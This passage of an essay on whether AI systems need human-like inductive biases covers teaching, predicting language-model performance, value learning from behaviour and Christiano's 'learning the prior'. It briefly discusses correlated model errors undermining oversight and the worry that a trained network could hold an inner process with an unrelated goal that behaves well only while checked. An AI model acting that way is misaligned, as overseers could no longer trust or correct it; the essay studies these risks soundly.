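The benefit was less regular when each category filled a column of the grid. The researchers suspect that people have a strong prior against categories of that shape, and several students labelled the grid in patterns that looked like tiling. Teaching may therefore require a shared prior as well as shared similarity judgments.

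In this experiment machines taught people, but the household robot has to learn from a person. Sucholutsky and Griffiths' calculation about Alice and Bob suggests that mismatched similarity judgments also waste information when a person teaches a machine. However, some vision models that matched people poorly still learned well from a few examples.

### Guessing where a language model will succeed

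People also generalise when they check a system. Nobody can try a language model on every question, so users try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

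They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's judgments, and used its predictions to test how well eight larger models met human expectations. For users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57 out of 1, and the lowest score was 0.47. For users who wanted to be 99 per cent sure, GPT-4 came last, but the eight scores ranged only from 0.38 to 0.39. The scores also depend on BERT's estimates of what people believe, so the reversal is weak evidence about GPT-4 in particular.

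Vafa and colleagues also use an imaginary case to explain how a more capable model can be worse to rely on. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will naturally trust it with a single-variable one. If she asks it about all three subjects equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. She uses the first model only for arithmetic, so it gives her no wrong answers. The second model still gives her more correct answers in total, so which model serves her better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

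Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in only a few ways. For instance, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake. A machine that misunderstands in an unfamiliar way might pass the exam and fail afterwards, like the program in the lamp world that agreed with a person until all three lamps were lit.

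In one study, seven language models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 per cent of the definitions were correct. But when asked for an example of a concept they had defined correctly, the models failed 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. These models are now fairly old, and the comparison with people assumes that anyone who can define a concept can also use it, when many people who can explain what a Shakespearean sonnet is would struggle to write one. Still, an exam designed to catch human mistakes may miss mistakes that no human makes.

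### Partners in thought

In *Building machines that learn and think with people*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) call for "thought partners", machines that work with a person to plan, learn or solve a problem rather than only follow instructions. They say the system and the person should understand each other and share an accurate picture of the world. They doubt that training on more human text and feedback will reliably achieve this, and propose building explicit models of how people reason.

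One of their examples is a program called CLIPS. If a cook who is kneading dough asks for help with the vegetables, CLIPS can infer that the cook is making a pizza and use that goal to interpret the request. Another program, WatChat, helps programmers who don't understand why their code gave a certain result. It works out which mistaken belief about the language would have led the programmer to expect a different one, then explains the mistake.

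WatChat has to represent the programmer's mistake without making it. If it only reproduced her mistake, it would predict the same wrong result and could not correct her. Collins and colleagues therefore distinguish "human-centric" systems, whose behaviour people can understand, from "human-like" ones. Their argument supports building machines that can predict how people generalise, which is a weaker requirement than generalising in the same way.

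Language models still seem far from reliably anticipating what users expect. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) tested how well six models could predict what users would expect from a response. Users expressed about three expectations on average, but the best model anticipated only around 40 per cent of them, even when it made many more than three predictions. The models were better at anticipating how users wanted an answer organised than at anticipating practical requirements.

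### Why more instructions may not be enough

A case in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) suggests that if a machine doesn't share our habits, we can't make up for that by giving it complete instructions. A teacher trains a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil continues the series correctly from 2 up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The earlier examples don't rule out his version of the rule. If the teacher gives him a second rule for applying the first, he can misapply that one too.

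The philosopher Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical argument in 1982. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If she now works out 68 + 57, she will answer 125. A sceptic asks what makes this the right answer, given what she has meant by "plus" until now:

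1. Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition.
2. Any instructions she gave herself use words, such as "count", that the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way.
3. Her dispositions determine what she would answer, including her mistakes, but not what she should answer.
4. So no fact about her determines that she meant addition.

Building a calculator wouldn't answer the sceptic, because its parts can break and nothing in the parts determines which of their movements count as faults.

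Goodman's riddle about grue concerns what to expect from emeralds, while Kripke's concerns what somebody meant. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts the sceptic's conclusion and explains talk of meaning through the community. People say that someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and no deeper fact makes the answers agree.

Kripke's argument supports the practical claim, because it implies that instructions work only among those who extend them to new cases in similar ways. But it requires agreement only in answers, so a machine that reached our answers by a very different route would qualify, provided that it continued to agree with us in new cases. A shared prior is one way to achieve that, but the argument doesn't show that it is the only way.

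Many philosophers reject Kripke's reading. In 1984 John McDowell stressed Wittgenstein's remark that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation. Someone trained to follow signposts just follows them, without first choosing among theories of what they mean. McDowell thinks this removes the sceptical problem, but he still thinks understanding depends on training in a shared practice. A machine without that training would need another way to reach the same responses.

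### When the checker has the same blind spots

If a machine shares its user's biases, the user may be unable to see some of its mistakes. For example, a gambler who expects tails after a run of heads will approve a forecast of tails from a machine with the same bias, and the machine's forecasts won't correct his error.

Shared biases can make a system easier to instruct but harder to check. As an invented example, suppose a machine with human biases makes mistakes in 5 out of 100 tasks, and its user overlooks 3 of them because she would have made the same mistakes. A machine with unfamiliar biases makes 15 mistakes, but they look so strange that she overlooks only 1. The second machine gives her much more work, because she has to correct 14 mistakes instead of 2, but fewer mistakes get past her. If each undetected mistake could injure someone, she should probably prefer the second machine.

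Research on language models gives some evidence of this problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. This makes it riskier to use one model to check another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Even unrelated forecasters would show some correlation, because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. Both results concern models that resemble one another, but a person checking a machine that has learned human biases would face the same problem.

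Given this objection, the practical claim has to distinguish between interpreting a request and predicting what will happen. The robot needs the woman's biases to work out which objects she means by "things like this", but not to predict how much weight a shelf can hold. It would be more useful if it could warn her when her own estimate was wrong. The two tasks are not always easy to separate. If she asks it to put the glasses "somewhere safe", the robot needs to know both what she would count as safe and where glasses actually tend to break.

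### Trusting a machine because it seems human

Resemblance can also lead people to trust a machine where they shouldn't. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT school mathematics problems. It answered 82 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, but its success was unrelated to how difficult people found each problem. People still expected it to do worse on the problems that humans find hard.

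In another of their experiments, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to the AI or to a human. Humans answered 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66 per cent of both correctly. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. After 60 choices with feedback, 34 per cent of participants chose the AI for everything if it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15 per cent if the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had just under 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

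*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar tendency. Participants predicted the decisions GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to the decisions people made than to GPT-4o's.

These experiments show what can go wrong when a machine seems human but has different strengths. If the problems people find difficult had also been difficult for ChatGPT, the participants' expectations would have been more accurate. The objection is therefore strongest against superficial resemblance, such as a name or a typing effect, but it also applies to partial resemblance in the biases themselves, since users can't easily tell where the resemblance ends. By making a machine somewhat more human-like, a designer may encourage more trust than the change justifies.

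### Translating between different biases

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that a system can be predictable without being human-like. Their example is the calculator, which is nothing like a person but whose behaviour we predict easily. In their experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. The participants then bid to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success.

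The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But people who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen them on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did not clearly avoid the tool that failed in the less human way. However, failure on the simplest diagrams is an easy pattern to notice, and language models' errors don't usually follow such a clear pattern.

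For a more complicated system, designers could add a translation layer, a separate component to turn people's requests into terms the system can use and explain its behaviour to them. Suppose a system in the number game has learned "powers of two except 32". If the explanation is only "powers of two", a user will expect the system to accept 32. The explanation has to include the exception because she wouldn't guess it. The translation layer therefore needs a good model of how people generalise, even if the rest of the system doesn't share their prior.

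Vafa and colleagues used BERT as a modest version of such a model. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's expectations and one that hadn't, BERT ranked the two correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4 was correct only 64 per cent of the time, but it was given ten examples, while BERT was trained on more than 18,000. A translation layer could use such predictions to warn users when success on one question is likely to give them false confidence about another.

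One translation layer might also have to serve many people who generalise differently. Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated teachers that adapted their examples to their students' grids. These teachers did well with one student, but average performance fell quickly as the class grew and the students' grids differed more. Individual explanations would avoid this, but the translation layer would need a separate model of each user.

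If translation works, engineers no longer have a practical reason to give the whole system human biases. They could use whichever prior best predicts how proteins fold and leave communication to the translation layer. But users would still have to check the translation layer, and they could compare only a finite number of its explanations with what the system does. Even if all of those explanations were accurate, the next one could leave out an exception like 32.

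## Does learning human values require a human-like prior?

If a translation layer fails to mention that a system rejects 32, somebody will eventually discover this by entering 32. People discover many factual errors this way. A forecaster whose prior makes rain too likely will see more dry days than expected and learn to expect less rain.

Errors about values can survive any number of observations. Suppose a model infers that a man who works every weekend wants to live like that, when he would be better off stopping. Another hundred weekends of work would fit that inference, and if he stops, the model can infer that his wishes have changed. It can correct wrong predictions about facts such as his tiredness on Monday and his regret at sixty. But those facts don't settle what he ought to have wanted, because someone still has to decide how much the regret counts.

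Value learning means inferring what people value from their behaviour, judgments or words so that a system can act on it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) traces the difficulty of doing this to Hume's argument that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Choices, rankings, corrections and stated preferences are all facts about people, so a method that learns from them needs a further premise to reach conclusions about what would be good for someone.

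### One dieter and three strange explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers what people want from what they do. It searches for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. This function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what may be the method's largest application. A team used it to learn travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

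These methods usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip. This assumption is reasonable for drivers who occasionally miss a turn, but it works badly for systematic mistakes, because a mistake that someone makes every time looks like a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming rationality. They divide a person into a reward function R, which covers what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. Her policy π is the complete pattern of what she does in every situation, and

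p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows a person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help. They prove in one line that every reward function is still compatible with every policy, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

To see what this allows, consider an invented woman whose policy covers only two situations. When people ask, she says that she is dieting. When they offer her cake, she eats it. Most of us would say that she wants to lose weight but gives in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs of planner and reward, which explain her behaviour differently:

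| Explanation | Says she is dieting | Denies it | Eats the cake | Declines it | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Produces her policy whatever the rewards are |
| She is fully rational | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the higher reward |
| She is fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lower reward |

All three explanations predict that she will say she is dieting and then eat the cake. The same construction works for a policy that covers a whole lifetime, since the rewards are chosen to fit whatever the person does.

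Each explanation implies a different way to help her. If she wants nothing, what anyone does makes no difference. If she is fully rational, a helpful robot should bring more cake and keep asking about the diet. If she is anti-rational, it should get her to decline the cake and to stop saying she is dieting. A friend who thought she was giving in to temptation might instead keep the cake out of sight and let her talk about her diet as much as she liked.

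An observer can't rely on a cautious course of action either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. Whatever the observer does, there is some reward function compatible with the behaviour under which the shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

### Why simplicity does not pick the sensible explanation

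The no-free-lunch theorem loses much of its force once we assume that the world is fairly simple, so it is natural to try the same remedy here. The three explanations in the table look contrived, and a prior that favours short programs might be expected to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it won't:

1. A program that describes any compatible pair becomes a program for the woman's policy if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward.
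2. A program for her policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair if we add a few lines, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest".
3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits her behaviour.

If c is the length of the extra lines, the sensible pair can be at most c bits shorter than a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible pair is much longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, people who had just looked at the last digits of their social security numbers offered more for goods if the digits were high. A full account of human planning would have to explain why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such information beyond what the policy already contains. If the sensible pair needed 1,000 extra bits,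 a prior based on program length would favour a degenerate pair by 2^1,000 to 1.

They argue for this last step but offer it as a conjecture, without a proof. Even if the conjecture is false, though, simplicity fails to single out the sensible pair, because reversing both the planner and the rewards produces the same behavior. Suppose that declining the cake is worth 5 to the woman in the long run and eating it is worth 2 at once, but her planner counts later rewards at only a third of their value. She compares 2 with about 1.7, and eats. Now change the rewards to −5 and −2, and let the planner choose whichever option looks worse. It compares −2 with about −1.7, and she eats again. The reversed pair is only a couple of minus signs longer, but a robot that relied on it would give her the cake, since −2 is better than −5.

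Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem. Someone could choose a reference machine that gives the sensible pair a very short program, but they would already have to know which pair was sensible to build it.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. This may be the best argument for giving a value learner a human-like prior, since people's shared assumptions apparently let them infer what others want, which simplicity alone can't do.

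### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn people's biases along with what they want. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A machine that assumed the wrong bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

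The experiments used simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, too confident or too cautious, or gave in to nearby temptations, and each kind also had a version whose choices were partly random. A neural network learned to imitate how the agents planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

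The researchers knew that the theorem ruled out learning without assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar tasks, and added one further assumption, either that the learner knows the true rewards on some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal. They built in the latter by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner.

| Method | Average share of available reward, per cent |
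|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0 |
| Assume the agent is noisily rational | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6 |

Without the near-optimal start, the method learned almost nothing useful about what the agents wanted, but it was better at predicting what they would do. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed in place, it predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal. Judging the two versions by their predictions would therefore have favoured the one that was worse at learning what the agents wanted.

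Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the network planned only approximately. When the agent was optimal, a program that planned exactly recovered 98 per cent of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 87 per cent. When the agent was optimal except for noise in its choices, the exact program recovered only 9 per cent. The study had no human participants, and Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases on different tasks.

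The experiment supports Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that a learner needs an extra assumption, but also suggests the assumption can be brief. The assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want rules out the anti-rational dieter, and a learner could start from it without sharing any other human expectation.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more detailed assumption called resource rationality. On this view, many human errors come from making sensible use of limited time and attention. A learner should therefore give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. The woman's careful plan to diet would count for more than her decision to take a slice of cake during a conversation.

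This excludes a planner that ignores rewards and one that reverses them. It less clearly excludes the fully rational dieter, whose planner computes very little because her rewards are already fitted to her actions. To reject that interpretation, the learner also needs assumptions about what people plausibly want, since "saying that one is dieting" is an odd thing to want for its own sake.

A learner that knows someone's bias can sometimes learn more about her preferences than it could if she were rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can tell which one it is.

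### Can she simply tell us?

The woman said she was dieting, and most people would treat this as good evidence that she wants to lose weight. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, however, speaking is just another action, and the fully rational dieter in the table gets a reward for saying those words. Her statement supports the ordinary explanation only if the learner assumes that what people say about their wants is mostly true.

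*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two worlds would produce the same archive of a person's life, but the person prefers a different action in each. Any procedure that uses only the archive must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the archive is. Reliable statements of preference could distinguish the worlds, but the learner needs some reason to trust them.

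We trust thermometers on a similar basis, but we can check a thermometer by seeing whether water freezes when it reads zero. We can check the woman's statement only against more of her behaviour, such as thanking a friend who hides the cake, and the degenerate explanations can fit that behaviour too.

The assumption that people are usually sincere is easy to state and often correct, but the learner must still decide what to do when statements conflict. The woman may be sincere both when she says at breakfast that she wants to lose weight and when she says at the party that life is too short to refuse cake.

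### What later proofs allow a learner to identify

Even a noisily rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. Rawat and Rust show that one can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If the woman eats cake on 80 per cent of occasions, eating gets a reward of about −0.22 and declining gets about −1.61. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly, but they may give bad predictions when her circumstances change.

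Observing a person in different circumstances can help identify her rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers two decision problems with the same rewards but different consequences for each action, or different degrees of concern for the future. If the problems differ enough, her behaviour in both determines the rewards up to a constant. Because the theorem assumes that her choices are noisily optimal, it resolves the ambiguity that remains for a nearly rational person but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

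The assumption may also have to be very accurate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if a learner is wrong about how much a person discounts later rewards, however slightly, the reward it infers can in the worst case be nearly unrelated to the true one. Typical errors in the inferred reward may be much smaller, but the result is still a warning for anyone modelling the dieter, because how much she discounts the future is what is in dispute.

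What an observer can learn about people's values also depends on how it assumes they make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that their mistakes become negligible on average, it can infer their favourite action in each situation but cannot, in general, infer how they rank the others. If it assumes they are noisily rational, it can estimate the rewards themselves.

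Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that some biases are invisible to an observer who sees only actions. For example, if a diner remembers 40 per cent of her bad meals as good, and half the meals at her local restaurant are good, she will remember 70 per cent of her meals there as good (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). She will return as often as an unbiased diner with the same starting beliefs whose local restaurant serves good meals 70 per cent of the time. An observer who doesn't see the meals can only guess which diner it is watching.

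Intervening can reveal a bias that depends on what a person already believes. If an observer arranged a run of bad meals at a restaurant, an unbiased diner would stop going, while one with a strong confirmation bias would explain the meals away and keep returning. The same test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on belief. It also requires the observer to deliberately make things go wrong for people, who may not accept this from a system meant to help them.

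Every positive result here limits the planners that the learner will consider, so none contradicts the theorem. Some recent methods still make quite strong assumptions. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that rational artificial agents could reproduce people's value-based decisions.

### Could people's judgments make an answer correct?

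So far the learner's difficulty has been finding out what someone wants. The constitutive claim raises the separate issue of whether some questions about value have any answer apart from how people generalise.

Philosophers call concepts such as harm "thick" because they combine description with evaluation. A surgeon who cuts a patient open usually doesn't harm him, but someone who cuts off a stranger's hair may. Reading a woman's diary may harm her even if she never finds out, and deleting a child's saved game may also be a harm. Damaged tissue, lost money and pain each fit some of these cases but not others. Tan and colleagues argue that a list of observable features can't replace thick concepts.

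At its strongest, the constitutive argument for a concept such as "fair" runs:

1. People's past judgments about fairness fit many ways of extending the concept to new cases.
2. No property that one could specify without reference to human concerns separates the fair cases from the unfair ones.
3. So only people's own way of going on could make one extension correct.
4. So the human way of generalising is part of what makes a judgment about a new case correct.

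If this is right, a machine with a tidier notion of fairness is using the word for something else, not discovering something about fairness that people missed. Wittgenstein's pupil, who was told to keep adding 2 and wrote 1,004 after 1,000, was in much the same position. One person can still be wrong about what is fair, and so can a crowd that would change its mind after more thought. But if everyone would still call an arrangement fair after full reflection, then on this view it cannot be unfair.

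Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, reject step 3. Richard Boyd suggested in 1988 that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship and cooperation. On his view, people could all be wrong about what is good, just as they could all be wrong about which animals are fish. Societies that accepted slavery were mistaken about it, and a machine that generalised exactly as they did would have repeated the mistake. A human-like bias about fairness would then be, at best, evidence about what is fair.

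Under moral realism, moral views can again be wrong, but their errors aren't as easy to detect as those in a weather forecast. Experience can show that an institution makes people miserable, but someone who thinks their misery doesn't matter has made no false prediction about it. In Boyd's version, goodness also depends on human needs, so a learner would have to know a great deal about people even if their opinions didn't determine what is good.

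The constitutive claim seems most plausible for matters close to custom, such as who should go next in a queue. It is much less plausible for slavery, because most people now think an entire society could be wrong about it.

### Norms for a role

Tan and colleagues think much of this search for a person's true reward function is misguided. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. The woman may care about her health and about sharing a cake with her friends without a settled ranking of the two. In that case, she has no true reward function for the learner to find.

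They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A good assistant would not have to decide what the woman really wants. It might remind her about the diet if she had asked for reminders, serve the cake if she requested it, and avoid manipulating her either way.

Learning norms requires less of the learner, and people can discuss and revise norms, which they can't do with a hidden reward function. But norms also have to cover new cases. "Manipulate" is as thick a concept as "harm", and an assistant that must not manipulate people has to decide whether putting the cake on a high shelf counts as manipulation.

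People's conduct also underdetermines the norms behind it. In the test environment *NormGym* (2026), the OpenAI language model GPT-5.6 Sol had to infer the rules that other agents were following. The researchers retested it on eight norms it had mastered, after giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit that nobody was ever punished for breaking, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every step. The model did as well as before on most of the norms, but worse on two that forbade using a particular door. In one of these, it mistook the agents' pauses for queueing and giving way to each other.

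### Having a human prior and knowing one

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a value learner needs assumptions that a person's behaviour can't supply. This doesn't mean the learner must find those assumptions natural. Imagine a patient scientist from another planet who has none of our inductive biases and listens to people talk about the dieting woman. The scientist hears them say she gave in or has no willpower, but never hears anyone say she wants to be fat and keeps failing to avoid it.

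The visitor can check its predictions of what people will say about the next dieter against what they actually say. It can therefore study people's shared assumptions without holding them, just as psychologists can study a gambler's belief that tails is due without believing it themselves. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns inferring a person's wants from her behaviour, while the visitor is learning how people make that inference.

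To help the woman, the visitor also needs a rule to act on what people would judge her to want. A designer can supply that rule, but observation can't, because, as Hume argued, facts alone don't establish what ought to be done. A machine with a human prior would need a similar rule, since a swindler generalises about harm much as his victims do and still harms them.

John McDowell argued in 1981 that someone who doesn't at least appreciate the concerns behind a community's evaluative concept may be unable to tell which new cases it applies to. There are apparent counterexamples, such as a food inspector who can reliably apply a religion's dietary laws without keeping them. But the inspector is human and already shares most of the biases of the people who wrote those laws, so the example is little evidence that someone who shares none of them could do the same.

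The visitor's prior doesn't need to match ours, but it must give our way of judging enough probability for the visitor to learn it. Familiar cases can't rule out an account of human judgment that agrees with people about every familiar harm but disagrees with them about some new technology, just as the emeralds seen so far can't rule out that all emeralds are grue. The visitor's prior therefore has to make such an account less likely than the correct one.

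Accurate knowledge of humans would therefore be enough, and an alien learner could in principle have it. This holds even if the constitutive claim is true, because a learner that correctly predicts how people would apply "fair" to new cases gets the right answers even if it would apply the word differently itself. In practice, a human prior helps most with cases that nobody has judged yet. A person can consult her own reaction to the new technology, while the visitor has to predict human reactions from the record. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a way for machines to draw on such reactions.

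## Can a machine acquire the human way of generalising about values?

In 2020, Christiano proposed letting people judge the new cases and using the machine to find out what those people would need to know. He proposed this because he thought neural networks start from a worse prior than people do. Networks need far more examples, and when several rules fit the examples, a network may learn one that people would reject.

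Christiano considered a poor prior a safety problem, not just a performance problem, even though careful and careless developers have to work with the same prior. His first reason was that a poor prior may do the most harm on questions whose answers nobody can check, and questions about what people would want are often of this kind. His second was that a system with a simple, measurable goal may never need to answer such questions, so the handicap would fall mainly on systems meant to serve people.

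He also thought that a system with a bad prior could end up containing a better one. In a programming language where every character must appear ten times, a program that takes 1,000 characters in a sensible language would take 10,000. But a programmer could first write a translator for the sensible language, which would take 500 characters instead of 50, and then add the original program, for a total of 1,500. A search for short programs would favour the version with the translator. Similarly, training a network to predict well might produce a process inside it that reasons with a better prior. That process might have some unrelated goal and predict well only while somebody can check. Christiano considered it unclear how serious either problem would be in practice.

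### Putting the background assumptions into words

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) starts with a set of questions with known answers, D, and a different set, D*, that somebody wants answered. The usual method is to train a network on D and apply it to D*, so the network's prior determines how it generalises from one to the other. If D were small, a person could study it and answer the questions in D* herself. If D* were too long for her to finish, a network could learn from her answers to a random sample and predict the rest. The person would then do the generalising from D to D*, and the network would handle only questions from the same pool as its training examples, where an odd prior does the least harm.

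Usually D is far too large for anyone to study. Christiano therefore adds a text, z, containing background assumptions that a person can read, such as a few forecasting rules and estimates. A computer searches for the text that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Here P(z) is how probable people find the text before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they would assign to y as the answer to question x if they took the text as true. The sum covers every question in D. This is Bayes' rule with people supplying both the prior and the likelihoods. Each judgment concerns only one question, and networks learn to predict these judgments so that people don't have to make billions of them. People then use the best text to answer a sample of D*, and a network predicts their answers to the rest.

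In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. The people helping know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. One possible text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. Another gives the rule that any picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both fit the labelled photographs, and a network might easily learn the rule about white pixels. People find the description of the dog much more plausible, so the search should select it, and someone who reads it will recognise a husky on grass.

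Enough evidence can overcome this protection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people consider the description of the dog a million times more probable than the snow text, an advantage of about 20 bits. If the two texts fit the photographs equally well, the dog text wins. But some of the dogs may be blurred or half hidden, so that readers of the dog text give the correct label a probability of 0.80, while readers of the snow text give it 0.95. Each photograph then favours the snow text by about a quarter of a bit, so 100 photographs favour it by about 25 bits, which puts it about 5 bits ahead overall. A third text, which described the dog and added that the photographer worked in winter, might beat both, but the search would have to find it.

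In a version of the scheme for values, D could contain people's past judgments about harm, and z could explain how an unfamiliar technology affects its users. People would then supply the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows can't come from behaviour alone. Barnes describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### Can people read what the machine has learned?

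The text z has to contain everything useful that a network would have learned from D. That might be possible for dog breeds, with some diagrams, but Barnes doubts that anyone could write helpful instructions for predicting how proteins fold. Christiano at first imagined z as a library, with two AI systems debating what it implies and quoting short passages to a human judge. In a later comment he expected z to be about as large as the network's weights and to look a lot like them. He admitted that this might only restate the original problem.

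Searching for the text is also hard, because text can't be improved smoothly through tiny adjustments as a network's weights can. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people propose texts and training a network to imitate those proposals.

Barnes also considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts carry written labels, such as "dog ears". The labels could be wrong. If someone labelled the part that detects snow as a husky detector, the network would still do well on the original photographs. A person might catch the mistake by noticing that snow alone triggers the answer "husky". Nobody knows whether people could check the labels of a large network this way.

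Even a network that imitates people well on average can occasionally fail badly. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, imagined one that learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions, with a 1 in 10N chance of a catastrophic answer on each. It has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through training without a catastrophe, and about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his scheme guarantees only average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution.

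### Learning from a few moral judgments

If someone scolds a household robot for stealing sweets, it should learn not to steal money either, without having to try it first. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked whether machines learn to generalise in this way more easily if they judge similarity as people do.

The researchers wrote 50 descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Groups of 20 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, including fairness and loyalty. Another 200 people and 20 language models judged how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then used one model's similarity judgments. It made 1,000 choices, each from ten actions out of a set of 25, and after each choice it received a slightly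 noisy version of the human rating. Finally, it chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

On these new actions, programs with more human-like similarity judgments generally chose better actions. The correlation between a program's representational alignment and the average rating of its chosen actions was 0.63 for morality, 0.35 for fairness and 0.23 for enjoyability. Alignment didn't help the programs predict how difficult people would find an action, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing it. In a control experiment, one program used the human similarity judgments and another treated descriptions of similar length as similar. On new actions, the first made about 18 immoral choices per 1,000 and the second about 438.

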